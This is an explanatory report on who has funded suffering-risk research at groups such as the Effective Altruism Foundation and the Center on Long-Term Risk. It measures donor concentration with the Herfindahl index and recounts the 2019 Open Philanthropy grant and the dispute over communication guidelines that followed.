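# Who has funded suffering-risk research, and how few funders there have been

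## The organizations, their sources of money and how to measure dependence

The Center on Long-Term Risk's *S-risks* (2017), a talk for newcomers, defines suffering risks, or s-risks, as risks of events that would cause suffering in cosmically significant amounts, where "significant" means relative to expected future suffering. The Center's *Beginner's guide to reducing s-risks* sorts these risks by cause. An incidental s-risk is a by-product of some other large goal, for instance when a civilization exploits digital minds for computation and ignores whether they suffer. An agential s-risk comes from deliberate harm, for instance by a malevolent ruler with powerful technology. A natural s-risk arises without any agent causing it, for instance when suffering like that of wild animals on Earth persists because nobody makes reducing it a priority.

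The usual argument for working on s-risks has three premises. The first, roughly the view called longtermism, is that influencing the long-run future is both important and feasible. The second is that reducing intense suffering is among the top moral priorities. The third is that averting the worst plausible outcomes is a better way to reduce such suffering than making typical futures somewhat less bad. People accept the second premise most readily if they hold some form of suffering-focused ethics, a family of moral views that give special priority to preventing suffering. On some of these views, an act that adds suffering can still be acceptable if it also secures a much greater amount of good, while on others, such as negative utilitarianism, no amount of good makes up for certain kinds of suffering.

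The argument needs all three premises, so a donor who rejects any one of them has a reason to give elsewhere. The Center on Long-Term Risk also concedes that the worst s-risks seem much less likely than human extinction, which weakens the case for anyone who expects the future to be very good on balance. It replies that most moral views count extreme suffering as bad, so a person unsure which view is right can still favour the work, which in principle widens the pool of donors.

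S-risk research probably has to rely on donations. Its beneficiaries lie in the future and cannot pay, and present-day readers don't need to because the groups give their work away. The Center for Reducing Suffering (2025), for example, offers all its books and essays free. Nonprofits in general are more likely to rely on donations the more their services benefit everyone at once, with no way to exclude people who do not pay. Chikoto, Ling and Neely (2016) cite an earlier test of this pattern in *The Adoption and Use of the Hirschman–Herfindahl Index in Nonprofit Research*. According to the Charity Commission's *Center on Long-Term Risk*, an entry in the official register for England and Wales, donations made up about 98 percent of that charity's 2024 income, and trading and fees brought in nothing.

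### The organizations

The Effective Altruism Foundation (EAF) was a group of nonprofits that ran projects to reduce suffering. It began in Switzerland and had affiliates in Germany and the US. It was named after effective altruism, a movement of people who try to use evidence and reasoning to benefit others as much as possible. Its Swiss foundation has been in formal liquidation since December 2024.

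The Center on Long-Term Risk (CLR) began inside that family as the Foundational Research Institute (FRI) and moved to an independent British charity at the end of 2021. It mainly studies how to keep advanced AI systems out of catastrophic conflict, because it believes s-risks most likely involve such systems. The Center for Reducing Suffering (CRS) is smaller and works on suffering-focused ethics as well as s-risks. The two are linked through Tobias Baumann, a long-standing member of the CRS team who is also a trustee of CLR.

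The Cooperative AI Foundation, an offshoot with wider aims, funds research on how AI systems can cooperate with one another and with people, a field that Center on Long-Term Risk (CLR) staff helped to build up. The last organization, Macroscopic Ventures, is a funder that has supported both CLR and the Cooperative AI Foundation. According to the EA Forum wiki entry *Polaris Ventures*, it started in Switzerland in 2019 as the Center for Emerging Risk Research and became Polaris Ventures in July 2022. It has used its present name since early 2025.

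Of these five, only CLR and CRS are still active and state s-risk reduction as a central purpose. The Alignment Forum's wiki article *Risks of Astronomical Suffering (S-risks)* names the same two as the organizations with s-risk prevention as their primary research focus, and the career-advice group 80,000 Hours lists both as key organizations in the field. The other groups' work may well serve the same purpose. The EA Forum's *Macroscopic Ventures* lists Macroscopic's priorities as existential risks from conflict, misuse of AI by malevolent or fanatical actors, and AI welfare. This is close to a list of suspected causes of s-risks, though it does not use the term. The charitable objects in the Cooperative AI Foundation's *Trustees' Report and Financial Statements* (2024) are research on cooperative intelligence and public safety, and they do not mention suffering.

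Counting Macroscopic's commitment to the Cooperative AI Foundation, which totals $15 million, makes the field look much richer and more dependent on Macroscopic. That sum would cover about five years of CLR's spending at its 2024 level.

Legal wording is a poor guide to whether a group works on s-risks. The registered objects of the Center on Long-Term Risk (CLR) cover education about emerging technologies and do not mention suffering. Its s-risk aim appears instead in the trustees' description of its programmes in CLR's *Annual report and financial statements* (2024). The sensible test is therefore what a group tells the public it is trying to do. Even then, a donor may not share the recipient's purpose. In its appeal for 2023, CLR gave donors four reasons to support it, and only one was s-risk reduction. The others were its work on AI conflict, on acausal interactions (cases where agents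 who cannot affect one another still have reason to take each other's choices into account) and on longtermist questions in general.

### The forms money takes

Gifts from individuals are the simplest form of funding. *CRS Fundraiser 2025* (2025) describes the Center for Reducing Suffering (CRS) as "entirely funded by individual donors", though the group was also exploring applications for outside funding. One wealthy individual can give more than a hundred modest donors combined.

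Foundations and other institutions usually give money as grants, and the most important feature of a grant is whether it is restricted to a stated purpose. The recipient may spend general support, which accountants record as unrestricted, as it chooses. The Center on Long-Term Risk (CLR) has one restricted fund in its accounts, the CLR Fund, from which it makes grants to outside researchers. CLR has also received money for particular projects. The Cooperative AI Foundation and the Foresight Institute supported its research on training conditions that might make AI models spiteful, according to its *Annual Review & Fundraiser 2025* (2025). A large funder can also promise money over several years and pay it in yearly instalments, which makes the recipient's income more predictable but no less concentrated.

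Regranting means passing on money received from another donor. Sometimes the intermediary does little more than forward the money, and the donor uses it for tax reasons. The Center for Reducing Suffering's *Transparency* includes an offer of this kind for large donations, and in 2024 EAF's Swiss foundation was still accepting donations on CLR's behalf. In other cases the intermediary decides who gets the money, as CLR does with the CLR Fund. The original donor then has much less say over the final recipient, but the funding still ends if the donor stops giving.

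### Three measures of dependence

The most direct measure of dependence is the largest funder's share of income. Trustees can use it to see how much money the charity would lose if that funder left. However, it doesn't reflect how the rest of the income is divided. A charity with one funder at 60 percent and another at 40 gets the same score as a charity with one funder at 60 percent and forty donors at 1 percent each.

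The Herfindahl index takes every funder into account. Express each funder's contribution as a share of total income, square the shares, and add them:

H = s₁² + s₂² + … + s_N²

A single funder gives an index of 1. With N equal funders, the index is N × (1/N)² = 1/N, the minimum for that number of funders. The Nonprofit Open Data Collective gives the same range, from 1/N to 1, for the index as a measure of competition among nonprofits. The inverse, 1/H, is easier to interpret. It is the effective number of funders, or how many equal-sized funders would produce the same concentration.

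Suppose a charity gets 80, 15 and 5 percent of its income from three funders. The index is 0.80² + 0.15² + 0.05² = 0.64 + 0.0225 + 0.0025 = 0.665, and the effective number of funders is 1/0.665, or about 1.5, even though the charity has three. Adding a few small donors would barely change this. If five people giving 1 percent each replaced the 5 percent funder, the charity would have seven funders, but the effective number would still be about 1.5.

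The index's accuracy depends on the list of sources used to calculate it. Researchers on nonprofits mostly apply it to categories of revenue, such as donations, earned income and investments, because that is what tax data contain. Chikoto and colleagues show that merging revenue streams can hide differences in diversification. In their example, organization A has streams of $1, $49 and $50, and organization B has streams of $25, $25 and $50. If the first two streams are merged, both organizations have an index of 0.50. If they are kept separate, A scores 0.490 and B scores 0.375, so B is more diversified. Chikoto and colleagues also computed the index for 103,701 US nonprofits using three, four, seven and thirteen revenue streams, and found that merging streams often weakened the measured link between concentration and financial health.

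Nearly all of s-risk groups' income comes from donations. The consultancy Bridgespan (2025) found that most small and midsize US nonprofits also rely mainly on a single category of revenue. But a single category can contain two funders or two thousand, so any useful index of dependence for this field has to count funders.

A high index is not always bad. In the research that Chikoto and colleagues review, diversified revenue generally goes with greater financial stability but slower growth in financial capacity. One committed funder may let a small group hire researchers years before it could have raised the same sum from many donors, but the group's payroll then depends on one funder's decision.

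A group's runway is the number of months it could keep spending at its planned rate without new income, which is how long it could survive if such a decision went against it. A charity with £600,000 in reserve and planned spending of £50,000 a month has a runway of twelve months. Both CLR and CRS have used twelve months as a target. In its appeal for 2023, CLR said that nine months, its minimum goal at the time, would leave it enough time to try to win a grant from a large institution.

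Runway is also an ambiguous measure. A group can lengthen it without raising money by planning to spend less, and it depends on what counts as reserves. Under its reserves policy, the Center on Long-Term Risk keeps at least three months of operating expenses in its own bank accounts, and at least six months when it includes receivables, committed funding and money that regranting partners hold for it. The wider definition is reasonable, but it includes money the Center does not yet hold.

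### Indirect dependence

All these calculations assume that the funder named on a grant is the original source of the money. Suppose funder A directly provides 50 percent of a charity's income, and a foundation that gets 80 percent of its money from A provides another 20 percent. A's real share is then 50 + (0.80 × 20) = 66 percent.

Suppose three unrelated donors each supply 10 percent of the charity's income, making up the rest of its funding. Going by the names on the grants, the index is 0.25 + 0.04 + 0.03 = 0.32, or 3.1 effective funders. If the foundation's money is traced to its original donors, and the 4 percent of the charity's income that came through the foundation but not from A came from one other person, the index rises to 0.467 and the effective number of funders falls to 2.1. The 66 percent measures the charity's exposure to A, not A's control over its funding. If the foundation's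 staff choose grantees freely, A cannot order them to drop the charity. A can only stop financing the foundation, which would then have to cut some of its spending.

CLR's own funding includes a small example of two funders that would be listed separately, though most of their money probably came from the same source. The Cooperative AI Foundation awarded £74,344 for a project at CLR in 2025 and 2026, on how AI models acquire goals such as spite. Macroscopic, which also funds CLR directly, had given the foundation $3.0 million for 2024. Converted into pounds, that was nearly all of the foundation's income of £2.37 million. The overlap may shrink as the foundation finds other partners. It has since launched a $10 million call for research with Google DeepMind, Schmidt Sciences and the British research agency ARIA.

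These organizations are also linked by people, and no index based on money measures those links. Jesse Clifton led CLR until January 2025 and has since become a grantmaking officer at Macroscopic and a trustee of the Cooperative AI Foundation.

### What the public record contains

Most of the evidence comes from three kinds of document. The first is the grant database, which some large funders publish, listing the recipient, the amount and often the purpose of each grant. The EA Forum entry *Effective Altruism Foundation* uses one such database to total what EAF had received from Open Philanthropy, a large US grantmaker, by July 2022. But these databases list the legal recipient, and when s-risk research was one of several projects at EAF, a grant to EAF was not necessarily for that research.

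Audited accounts are the most reliable source for totals. They separate restricted from unrestricted income and show the reserves at the end of the year. They must also disclose gifts from related parties, meaning people or organizations with close ties to the charity, such as a trustee or an organization a trustee controls. They don't have to name ordinary donors, and the Center on Long-Term Risk (CLR) reports even its related-party gifts as a total without names. Accounts also arrive late. A CLR trustee signed the 2024 accounts at the end of October 2025.

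Budgets are more timely, but they list income that an organization only hopes to receive. The Center on Long-Term Risk's *Budget* (2024) puts expected income from unrestricted donations and grants on a single line, with one figure for a median scenario and a higher one for the full budget.

The Center on Long-Term Risk's *Transparency*, updated in October 2026, lists Coefficient Giving (formerly Open Philanthropy), Macroscopic, Community Foundation Ireland and the Survival and Flourishing Fund among CLR's institutional donors, but gives no amounts. CLR publishes amounts elsewhere without naming the donors, so only the funders' own records can match donors to amounts. Even a donor's name may not reveal where the money originally came from, since community foundations typically distribute money that private donors have placed with them.

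Some gifts are never publicly reported. In *May 2021* (2021), a report on grants from EA Funds' Long-Term Future Fund, the managers say they can refer applicants who dislike public reporting to private donors, whose grants need no public report. Regranting can also make the same money appear twice. Adding EAF's 2024 income to CLR's, for example, counts some donations once when EAF receives them and again when EAF passes them on to CLR.

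An estimate of concentration will therefore often have to be a range. Suppose a complete database shows that one funder gave 40 percent of a charity's income, and nobody outside the charity knows who gave the other 60 percent. If it all came from one private donor, the index is 0.16 + 0.36 = 0.52, and the charity has 1.9 effective funders. If it came from thousands of small donors, the index is barely above 0.16, and the effective number is close to 6.25. If it came from one private donor who also finances the funder in the database, the effective number is 1.

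## 2011 to 2018: volunteers, pledged donations and the first large donors

S-risk research began as unpaid work. Brian Tomasik put his essays on utilitarianism online in 2006. He renamed them "Essays on Reducing Suffering" in 2008, according to Timelines' *Timeline of Foundational Research Institute*, and worked as a software engineer at Microsoft from 2009 to 2013. EA Forum's *Brian Tomasik* credits one of his essays with the first explicit argument for earning to give, which means taking a well-paid job to donate much of the income.

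Tomasik co-founded the Foundational Research Institute (FRI) in July 2013 and left Microsoft that October to do research. FRI had no expenses that year because volunteers did all the work, and in 2014 it spent 28,422 US dollars, according to the Center on Long-Term Risk.

Two Swiss associations, GBS Switzerland and Effective Altruism Switzerland, were FRI's first institutional home. GBS Switzerland, in Basel, was the local chapter of the Giordano Bruno Stiftung, a German humanist foundation. The foundation's *Effective Altruism* announced a joint project to promote the movement's ideas, such as comparing charities by how much good they do per unit of money. Much of the audience was students, and university groups in Basel, St. Gallen and Bern held 40 talks and meetups in 2014. Effective Altruism Switzerland helped pay for the same projects and employed some of the staff. Both associations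 also hosted FRI's work in 2015. That November, GBS Switzerland transferred its activities and funds to the new Effective Altruism Foundation (EAF), and Effective Altruism Switzerland dissolved in December.

### The early donors

The Effective Altruism Foundation's (EAF's) published finances go back to 2013, so there is little evidence about its funding in the two years before that. In 2013, individuals' donations made up 93 percent of its income and membership fees the other 7 percent. EAF lists supporters who pledged a percentage of their income to effective charities first among its major sources of funding. Its *Annual Financial Statement 2016*, which covers FRI, describes EAF's funding in a single sentence, which attributes it to private donors without naming any.

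Some of these donors were already giving large sums. In its explanation of the 2014 figures, EAF mentions "major early donations" that went to Effective Altruism Switzerland because it could offer tax deductions slightly earlier than GBS Switzerland. Effective Altruism Switzerland allocated about CHF 180,000 of the CHF 795,000 in donations that the two organisations allocated that year.

Institutions gave almost no money. The only grant in the Timelines chronology came in 2015 from the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with risks from powerful technologies. It went to Kaj Sotala, a researcher at FRI, and may never have passed through FRI's accounts.

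Staff and founders certainly gave labour, but whether they also gave money is unclear. Even after the volunteer period, FRI was cheap to run. Its provisional budget for 2018 was CHF 318,188 for five to nine full-time positions, or between CHF 35,000 and 64,000 per position, including all other costs. Staff who could have earned more elsewhere were probably subsidizing the research by accepting low salaries.

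### Raising for Effective Giving

EAF's best-known donors were poker players, though most of their money went to other charities. According to the EA Forum's *Raising for Effective Giving* (2022), the professional players Liv Boeree, Igor Kurganov, Phil Gruissem and Stefan Huber founded Raising for Effective Giving (REG) in 2014. REG recommended charities to players and asked them to pledge a percentage of their income. PokerGO News reported that over 300 had committed to giving 2 percent.

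Players also gave from individual prizes. Boeree and Kurganov won a team event at the 2017 World Series of Poker and donated half of the $273,964 prize, according to the Effective Altruism Foundation's *Annual Review 2017*. Ben Pollak finished third in that year's main championship and donated $105,000. The poker company PokerStars gave about $230,000 to the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) and Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, which both worked on risks from AI. Another poker company, 888poker, gave $90,000 to organizations recommended by the charity evaluator GiveWell.

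Despite the hundreds of pledges, the Effective Altruism Foundation (2017) reported that REG had collected around €3 million since 2014, most of it from a small number of large gifts by "high rollers". By then, EAF thought it had nearly exhausted the poker world as a source of donations. It had also tried the same model in fantasy sports, e-sports, corporate responsibility and finance, without success.

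Donors nevertheless continued to make large gifts. The Effective Altruism Foundation (2019) recorded $9.97 million in donations to other charities in 2018 through REG and EAF's regranting service, which let donors in Germany, Switzerland and the Netherlands deduct gifts to foreign charities from their taxes. More than half came from the Double Up Drive, a matching campaign that REG helped run in December. REG and the regranting service together cost EAF about $171,000.

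EAF estimated that $5.55 million of the 2018 total would not have reached effective charities without its work, and credited REG with $5.16 million of that. It called the estimate conservative, and some parts were. For example, it examined the giving history of donors who gave $10,000 or more to the matching campaign and discounted their gifts accordingly. But it credited itself with all $2.72 million of the matching funds, reasoning that the matchers had learned about effective altruism through REG. EAF acknowledged that some of them would probably have come across it anyway.

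How much of this money went to s-risk work depends on what counts as s-risk work. Charities working on the long-term future received 32 percent of the 2018 total, or about $3.2 million, compared with 40 percent for global health and development and 23 percent for animal welfare. The Effective Altruism Foundation would have counted some of the 32 percent as s-risk reduction. It argued in *Donation Recommendations 2018* (2018) that MIRI's theoretical research was the approach to AI alignment most likely to produce safeguards against the very worst outcomes. But MIRI did not present itself as an s-risk organization, and most people who gave to it presumably wanted to prevent human extinction.

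The share was probably small if only money for groups with a stated s-risk purpose counts. The only such recipient identifiable among the charities REG promoted is the grantmaking fund that EAF opened in 2018. That fund had about $800,000 available by July 2019, which would equal only 8 percent of the 2018 total even if REG had raised all of it. Poker players may also have given to EAF directly, but EAF left such gifts out of REG's totals for 2014 and 2015.

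REG's total had passed $14 million by 2021, according to the *2021 ANBI standard form*, a disclosure for Dutch donors from the Effective Altruism Foundation (EAF). EAF stopped actively promoting REG that year to focus on s-risk research, it reported a year later. REG's main benefit to FRI may have been the contacts, since EAF planned to use its poker connections to find and advise major donors.

### EAF's money and the share for research

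In 2014 the Effective Altruism Foundation (EAF) and its predecessors received CHF 795,369 and granted 62 percent of it to other organizations, which the donors had chosen. In 2015 they granted 65 percent of CHF 1.12 million. The table leaves out these grants because including them would make s-risk research look like a negligible part of EAF. It uses EAF's figures for 2014 to 2016 and its provisional budget for 2018.

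| Year | Type of figure | All of EAF's own projects (CHF) | FRI (CHF) | FRI's share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2014 | Donations allocated | 300,434 | 29,204 | 10% |
| 2015 | Expenses | 391,271 | 72,261 | 18% |
| 2016 | Income | 1,438,566 | 566,579 | 39% |
| 2018 | Provisional budget | 953,679 | 318,188 | 33% |

The rows measure different things, so the trend is only approximate. The 2014 figure covers all research by the two associations, including a blog separate from FRI's website, and may overlap with the $28,422 that FRI spent that year. For 2013 we have only a rough split, with about 70 percent of expenses going to grants, 25 percent to Sentience Politics (a campaign for animals) and around 5 percent to everything else. The annual review for 2017 gives staff numbers instead of spending by project. EAF shrank from 25 full-time positions to 18.5 that year, after deciding that it had grown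 too fast in 2016.

FRI's income grew faster than its research in 2016. It spent CHF 245,154, more than three times as much as in 2015 but less than half of what it received, leaving a surplus of CHF 315,703. Wages were the largest expense at CHF 105,020, and travel and accommodation cost another CHF 55,675. At the end of 2017, FRI was still the best-funded part of EAF, with reserves for 16 months, compared with 11 months each for the fundraising and community-building projects.

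By 2018, FRI's share of the budget was also becoming a less complete measure of s-risk work. The community-building project, which had 28 percent of the budget, planned s-risk workshops with FRI and measured its success partly by how many people changed careers to reduce s-risks, including those who would earn to give for the cause.

### Did general donors subsidize s-risk research?

Besides FRI and REG, EAF ran Sentience Politics until it became independent in 2017, organized local effective altruism groups, and campaigned for Zurich to spend a percentage of its budget on effective development charities. Someone who gave to EAF to help animals or support the development campaign could have ended up funding s-risk research.

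The figures for 2016 make this look likely. Donors who restricted their gifts to one of EAF's projects gave CHF 372,375, of which 14 percent was for FRI. Other donors gave CHF 877,918 without restrictions, and EAF's board allocated half of that to FRI. Nearly 90 percent of FRI's donations that year therefore came from unrestricted gifts to EAF.

If the donors who gave unrestricted money had wanted the same split as those who restricted their gifts, FRI would have received about CHF 124,000 of the unrestricted money instead of CHF 438,622. The difference of about CHF 315,000 is almost exactly FRI's surplus for the year. So even on this assumption, FRI could have paid for its 2016 research without the subsidy, and the extra money built up its reserves.

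The true subsidy was probably smaller. Donors who cared mainly about animals had good reason to restrict their gifts, but those who trusted the board to favour FRI did not, so the restricted gifts probably understate how much support FRI had. EAF also reported that the board considered donors' interests and preferences, as well as its own judgement of which projects were most effective and could use more money.

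That judgement was hardly neutral, since the board's president, Lukas Gloor, and another member, David Althaus, published an essay in September 2016 that called reducing risks of astronomical suffering a neglected priority. A board is entitled to such a view, and these members were unpaid, but donors could consent to it only if they knew about it, and there is some reason to doubt that all of them did. *Our plans for 2017*, in which the Effective Altruism Foundation (EAF) invited readers to a winter fundraiser, listed "research into the risks of emerging technologies" last among its planned projects. A year later, EAF admitted in its annual review that it had communicated its priorities poorly and that many people at conferences did not know which projects belonged to it.

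Earmarking a gift for a project did not always increase that project's budget. If the board planned to spend CHF 100,000 of unrestricted money on community building and a donor gave CHF 20,000 for that purpose only, the board could move CHF 20,000 of the unrestricted money to FRI, leaving community building with no more than before. EAF warned donors about this in its "Effective Altruism Foundation plans for 2018", though it expected earmarking to make a difference in many cases. The exception was a small project on wild-animal suffering, which had a separate budget and was funded entirely by earmarked gifts.

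By the end of 2018, "subsidy" no longer described EAF's funding of FRI, because s-risks had become EAF's own priority. EAF had added s-risks to its published vision a year earlier, and the Effective Altruism Foundation (2018) told donors that its current focus was the worst s-risks from advanced AI, as it prepared to hand over community building and concentrate on research in 2019. It also stopped accepting earmarked donations, with possible exceptions for large ones, so small donors could no longer choose which part of EAF's work to fund. EAF stopped tracking expenses by project that year as well, so there is no comparable figure for FRI's share after the 2018 budget.

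### A very small number of donors

The same announcement contains the most important fact about EAF's finances in this period: it relied on "a very small number of donors" for 80 percent of its funding. EAF did not publish the number or the names. The Herfindahl index still gives an upper limit on how diverse its funding could have been. If k donors gave equal parts of the 80 percent and tiny gifts made up the rest, then

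H = k × (0.8/k)² = 0.64/k

and the effective number of funders is k/0.64. With three large donors that comes to 4.7, and with five it comes to 7.8. Unequal gifts among the large donors would lower both figures. EAF's dependence on a few funders thus began before Open Philanthropy's grant in 2019 and before the fund now called Macroscopic existed.

These donors made EAF much more secure. Its reserves grew from CHF 882,065 at the end of 2017 to $1.4 million a year later, when the franc and the dollar were worth about the same. Its runway grew from 11 months to 18. EAF considered this a reason for undecided donors to give elsewhere that year.

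EAF did not attribute any gift to cryptocurrency gains in its plans and reviews from these years, although prices had soared in 2017 and an existing donor may have profited privately. It reported spending about 100 hours in 2018 on fundraising in the blockchain community and another 100 on German philanthropists, with no major donations from either.

The Effective Altruism Foundation (EAF) concluded from these attempts that s-risks from AI were "particularly ill-suited for fundraising outside of the EA community". This is believable, because a donor has to accept many premises before the cause looks urgent. But the conclusion was also convenient for EAF, which wanted to spend less time on fundraising, and 200 hours is a weak test. Most of its early conversations with major philanthropists had led nowhere, and EAF thought it could have handled them more carefully. It stopped looking for outside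 donors while a handful of people provided most of its income.

### The EAF Fund

In 2018 the Effective Altruism Foundation (EAF) also became a grantmaker. Its *Launching the EAF Fund*, from that November, describes a fund to address the worst s-risks from AI. The fund, which later became the CLR Fund, was meant for researchers outside EAF. Its priorities were decision theory and bargaining, AI alignment methods that fail safely, AI governance, and broad questions of strategy. Gloor, Tomasik and EAF's co-director Jonas Vollmer decided on grants by majority vote.

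The fund had made two grants by then. According to the Center on Long-Term Risk's *CLR Fund*, Rethink Priorities, a research organization, received $26,000 in September to survey the moral views of effective altruists and public attitudes to wild-animal suffering. In November the philosopher Daniel Kokotajlo received $27,450 to free him from a year of teaching so he could study acausal interactions between AI systems. The fund's managers thought it unlikely that anyone else would have paid for the survey of effective altruists.

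The fund held $68,638 on November 27, and EAF expected to allocate between $400,000 and $1.5 million in the first year. Vollmer expected the money to come from individual effective altruists, from poker professionals through a matching campaign then under way, and perhaps from other large donors. The campaign still used the fund's original name, the REG Fund.

EAF promised never to spend the fund on its own work. Even so, its recommendations for 2018 ranked giving to EAF above giving to the fund, partly because EAF could move its own money to the fund but not take any back. EAF also planned to consider moving money there whenever its reserves exceeded 24 months of spending. The fund could therefore give outside researchers a new place to apply without bringing any new donors to the field. The following summer, EAF's *First application round of the EAF Fund* (2019) invited proposals for $800,000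 in funding, more than twice FRI's planned spending for all of 2018.

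## 2019: Open Philanthropy's grant and its terms

In July 2019, Open Philanthropy recommended a grant to EAF of $1,000,000 over two years for some aspects of its research and general operations. The grant added a large institution to the few private donors who paid for most of EAF's work. Two Open Philanthropy staff members, Nick Beckstead and Claire Zabel, investigated the grant. Open Philanthropy's main funders, according to its website at the time, were Cari Tuna and Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook.

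At $500,000 a year, the grant would cover about half of the $994,000 that the Effective Altruism Foundation (EAF) budgeted for 2020. That winter EAF asked other donors for $185,000, enough to raise its reserves from 15 to 18 months of spending.

A new funder this large could leave EAF's income more concentrated than before. If Open Philanthropy supplied half of the income and the existing donors kept their proportions within the other half, the Herfindahl index would go from H to 0.25 + 0.25 × H. If three equal donors had been giving 80 percent of the money, the effective number of funders would fall from 4.7 to 3.3. With two such donors, it would hardly change, from 3.1 to 3.0.

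### The published reasoning

Open Philanthropy explained the grant in a few sentences, which EAF's staff reviewed before publication. It said that it shared the value of preventing suffering, but believed that EAF's work, because it was speculative and focused on suffering, could be counterproductive if not communicated carefully. It had therefore felt "ambivalent" about EAF's work to date, although it was unambiguously positive about some projects, which it did not name. A major purpose of the grant was to encourage EAF, and Open Philanthropy's other grantees in the field, to approach longtermism with more emphasis on goals that different value systems share.

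People who hope for a vast and happy future and people who mainly want less suffering share some objectives, such as preventing a war between powerful AI systems. But the claim that the future will contain more bad than good divides them, because it suggests that human survival may not be worth protecting.

The explanation contains no assessment of EAF's research. Open Philanthropy classed the grant as support for the effective altruism community and later listed it in its grants database under "Global Catastrophic Risks Capacity Building". EAF told its donors that the money would also support its grantmaking.

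Open Philanthropy's decision to fund the general operations of an organization it felt ambivalent about seems odd. It makes most sense if Open Philanthropy expected EAF to change, or thought it had already begun to.

### The order of events

| Date | Event | Stated link to the grant |
|---|---|---|
| Late 2018 | EAF tells donors that it will hand over community building and concentrate on s-risk research | None |
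| January 2019 | EAF's wild-animal project merges into an independent charity | None |
| March 2019 | EAF's managers write the first version of their communication guidelines | EAF later names the grant as an example of the funder interest it expects from the guidelines |
| May 2019 | EAF holds a workshop in the San Francisco Bay Area for 21 researchers on AI safety and strategy | None, though Beckstead invited some people |
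| Early July 2019 | Beckstead updates a matching set of guidelines for other groups | None, though Beckstead also investigated the grant |
| July 2019 | Open Philanthropy awards the grant | |
| December 2019 | EAF publishes the guidelines and announces plans for a new name | EAF mentions the grant when explaining the guidelines, but not when explaining the new name |

Neither Open Philanthropy's explanation nor EAF's review of the year shows when the two began to discuss the grant. If they were already talking in March, EAF may have written its guidelines partly to win the money. If the talks started later, Open Philanthropy was responding to a change that EAF had made without the prospect of a grant.

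EAF's refocus on s-risks is easier to separate from the grant because EAF had announced it to donors the previous winter. EAF says it had also shifted earlier, doing less public moral advocacy and more research on reducing s-risks, in response to feedback it had sought from other longtermists over about four years. It considered this research more pressing anyway.

The refocusing was also less complete than later accounts suggest. In a history it calls simplified, the Center on Long-Term Risk writes that its projects other than s-risk research ended in 2019. EAF did hand over its community building in the German-speaking countries that year, to the Centre for Effective Altruism and local groups. But in December it was still raising money from poker players, with no plans to expand that work, and still passing on tax-deductible donations to other charities while it looked for someone to take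 over the service.

EAF also moved its headquarters from Berlin to London in 2019, saying it wanted to attract staff and work with researchers in London and Oxford. It gave up free office space, and its costs per employee rose. The grant presumably made the move easier to afford.

### The two sets of guidelines

EAF's managers feared that writing about s-risks could inspire violence. In *EAF's Guidelines for Discussing Astronomical Stakes (shared)*, Vollmer, Torges and colleagues (2019) describe a dangerous combination of three beliefs: that the future will probably contain more bad than good, that one should always maximize expected value from one's own point of view, even against the values of nearly everyone else, and that one should take such ideas literally and act on them. Someone who held all three might try to cause human extinction or obstruct efforts to prevent it.

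EAF already argued against the second belief and regarded the third as a core idea of effective altruism, so the guidelines focused on the first. They encouraged authors to write about practical ways to reduce s-risks "without mentioning how the future could be bad overall". EAF asked authors who still wanted to discuss the larger question to go beyond academic norms in presenting the best opposing arguments. They could also circulate such work privately. The advice covered all public communication, including personal blogs and scholarly publications.

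One of EAF's reasons was financial. Vollmer and colleagues expected cooperation with other groups to bring "increased access to large donors" and joint retreats with leading AI alignment researchers. They also warned that any association with violence would make large donors much harder to attract.

Beckstead made a matching request of other longtermists in *Guidelines for Discussing Longtermism and Existential Risks*. He asked them to acknowledge that the future might contain great suffering even if humanity survives, and to point out assumptions that suffering-focused readers might dispute. He also recommended mentioning ways to reduce astronomical harms, which he described as especially important to EAF, but only if they were comfortable doing so, had a receptive audience and kept to EAF's guidelines. Open Philanthropy, 80,000 Hours, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute and two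 other organizations endorsed the document.

EAF's managers wrote that Beckstead produced his guidelines in response to theirs, but he also contributed to theirs. A long passage about violence in the name of doing good appears almost word for word in both documents, and EAF credits Beckstead with the examples in its version. Under both sets of guidelines, authors should choose honesty or truth over cooperation if they can't reconcile them.

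### Knutsson's criticism

On July 18, 2019, Stefan Torges, one of EAF's two executive directors, sent both sets of guidelines to Simon Knutsson, a doctoral student in philosophy at Stockholm University who had worked as a researcher at FRI and was still affiliated with it. Torges called the guidelines a "coordinated effort" and accepted that EAF would promote s-risks and pessimism about the future less than before. He expected that, in return, more widely read texts would take EAF's perspective into account. EAF had already commented on important material at 80,000 Hours and on a forthcoming book about existential risk by the philosopher Toby Ord. Knutsson objected to the whole arrangement, and on July 29 he proposed that FRI remove him from its website.

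In October, Knutsson (2019) published a criticism asking whether the grant served partly to silence pessimistic views about ethics and the value of the future. Beckstead had investigated the grant and written one set of guidelines. His dissertation defended the view that the expected value of the future is astronomically great if humanity may survive for millions of years or more. EAF's guidelines discouraged authors from promoting roughly the opposite view and suggested Beckstead's dissertation as a possible citation.

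Knutsson wrote that he gathered from a conversation with a manager at EAF that Open Philanthropy might not have made the grant if EAF had not written its guidelines. He also wrote that he had heard, in essence, that he could probably get funding himself if he followed the guidelines.

The second claim matters because EAF was also a funder. Knutsson understood that the guidelines bound anyone EAF employed or funded. In 2019 the EAF Fund made six grants totaling $221,306 and had another $600,000 left to give. Researchers who wanted to work on s-risks probably had few other places to apply.

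Knutsson's other examples are about particular texts. His paper "The World Destruction Argument" responds to the common objection that negative utilitarianism would support destroying the world to end suffering. He argues that traditional utilitarianism has a similar problem, since it implies that one should kill everyone and replace them if this would maximize well-being. After a journal accepted the paper, Torges asked whether he had considered changing the title or abstract. Knutsson said no, and Torges did not pursue it. Jonas Vollmer, EAF's other executive director, told Knutsson that he might have discouraged an EA Forum post on the subject if its author had used a "world destruction" framing.

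Knutsson doubted that fear of violence was the whole motive. Beckstead and several endorsers of his guidelines had promoted forms of consequentialism that, in Knutsson's view, could also justify killing. Beckstead partly answers this objection in the guidelines, where he warns that naive consequentialism can lead to harm when people discuss matters of cosmic importance. He also asks longtermists of all kinds to emphasize moral uncertainty and other ideas that counter extremism.

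### The replies

After publishing the essay, Knutsson asked Open Philanthropy whether it had explicitly or implicitly made the grant conditional on the guidelines. A staff member replied that they had nothing to add to the published explanation. Knutsson put similar questions to Torges, including whether anyone at Open Philanthropy had suggested that guidelines would make a grant larger or more likely. In Knutsson's (2019) summary, Torges first said that he could not share further information, and then that EAF was not interested in engaging with Knutsson on the issue.

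In its December review of the year, EAF described the guidelines as a joint project with Beckstead and made them public. It also admitted two mistakes: not seeking feedback systematically enough and not publishing the guidelines sooner.

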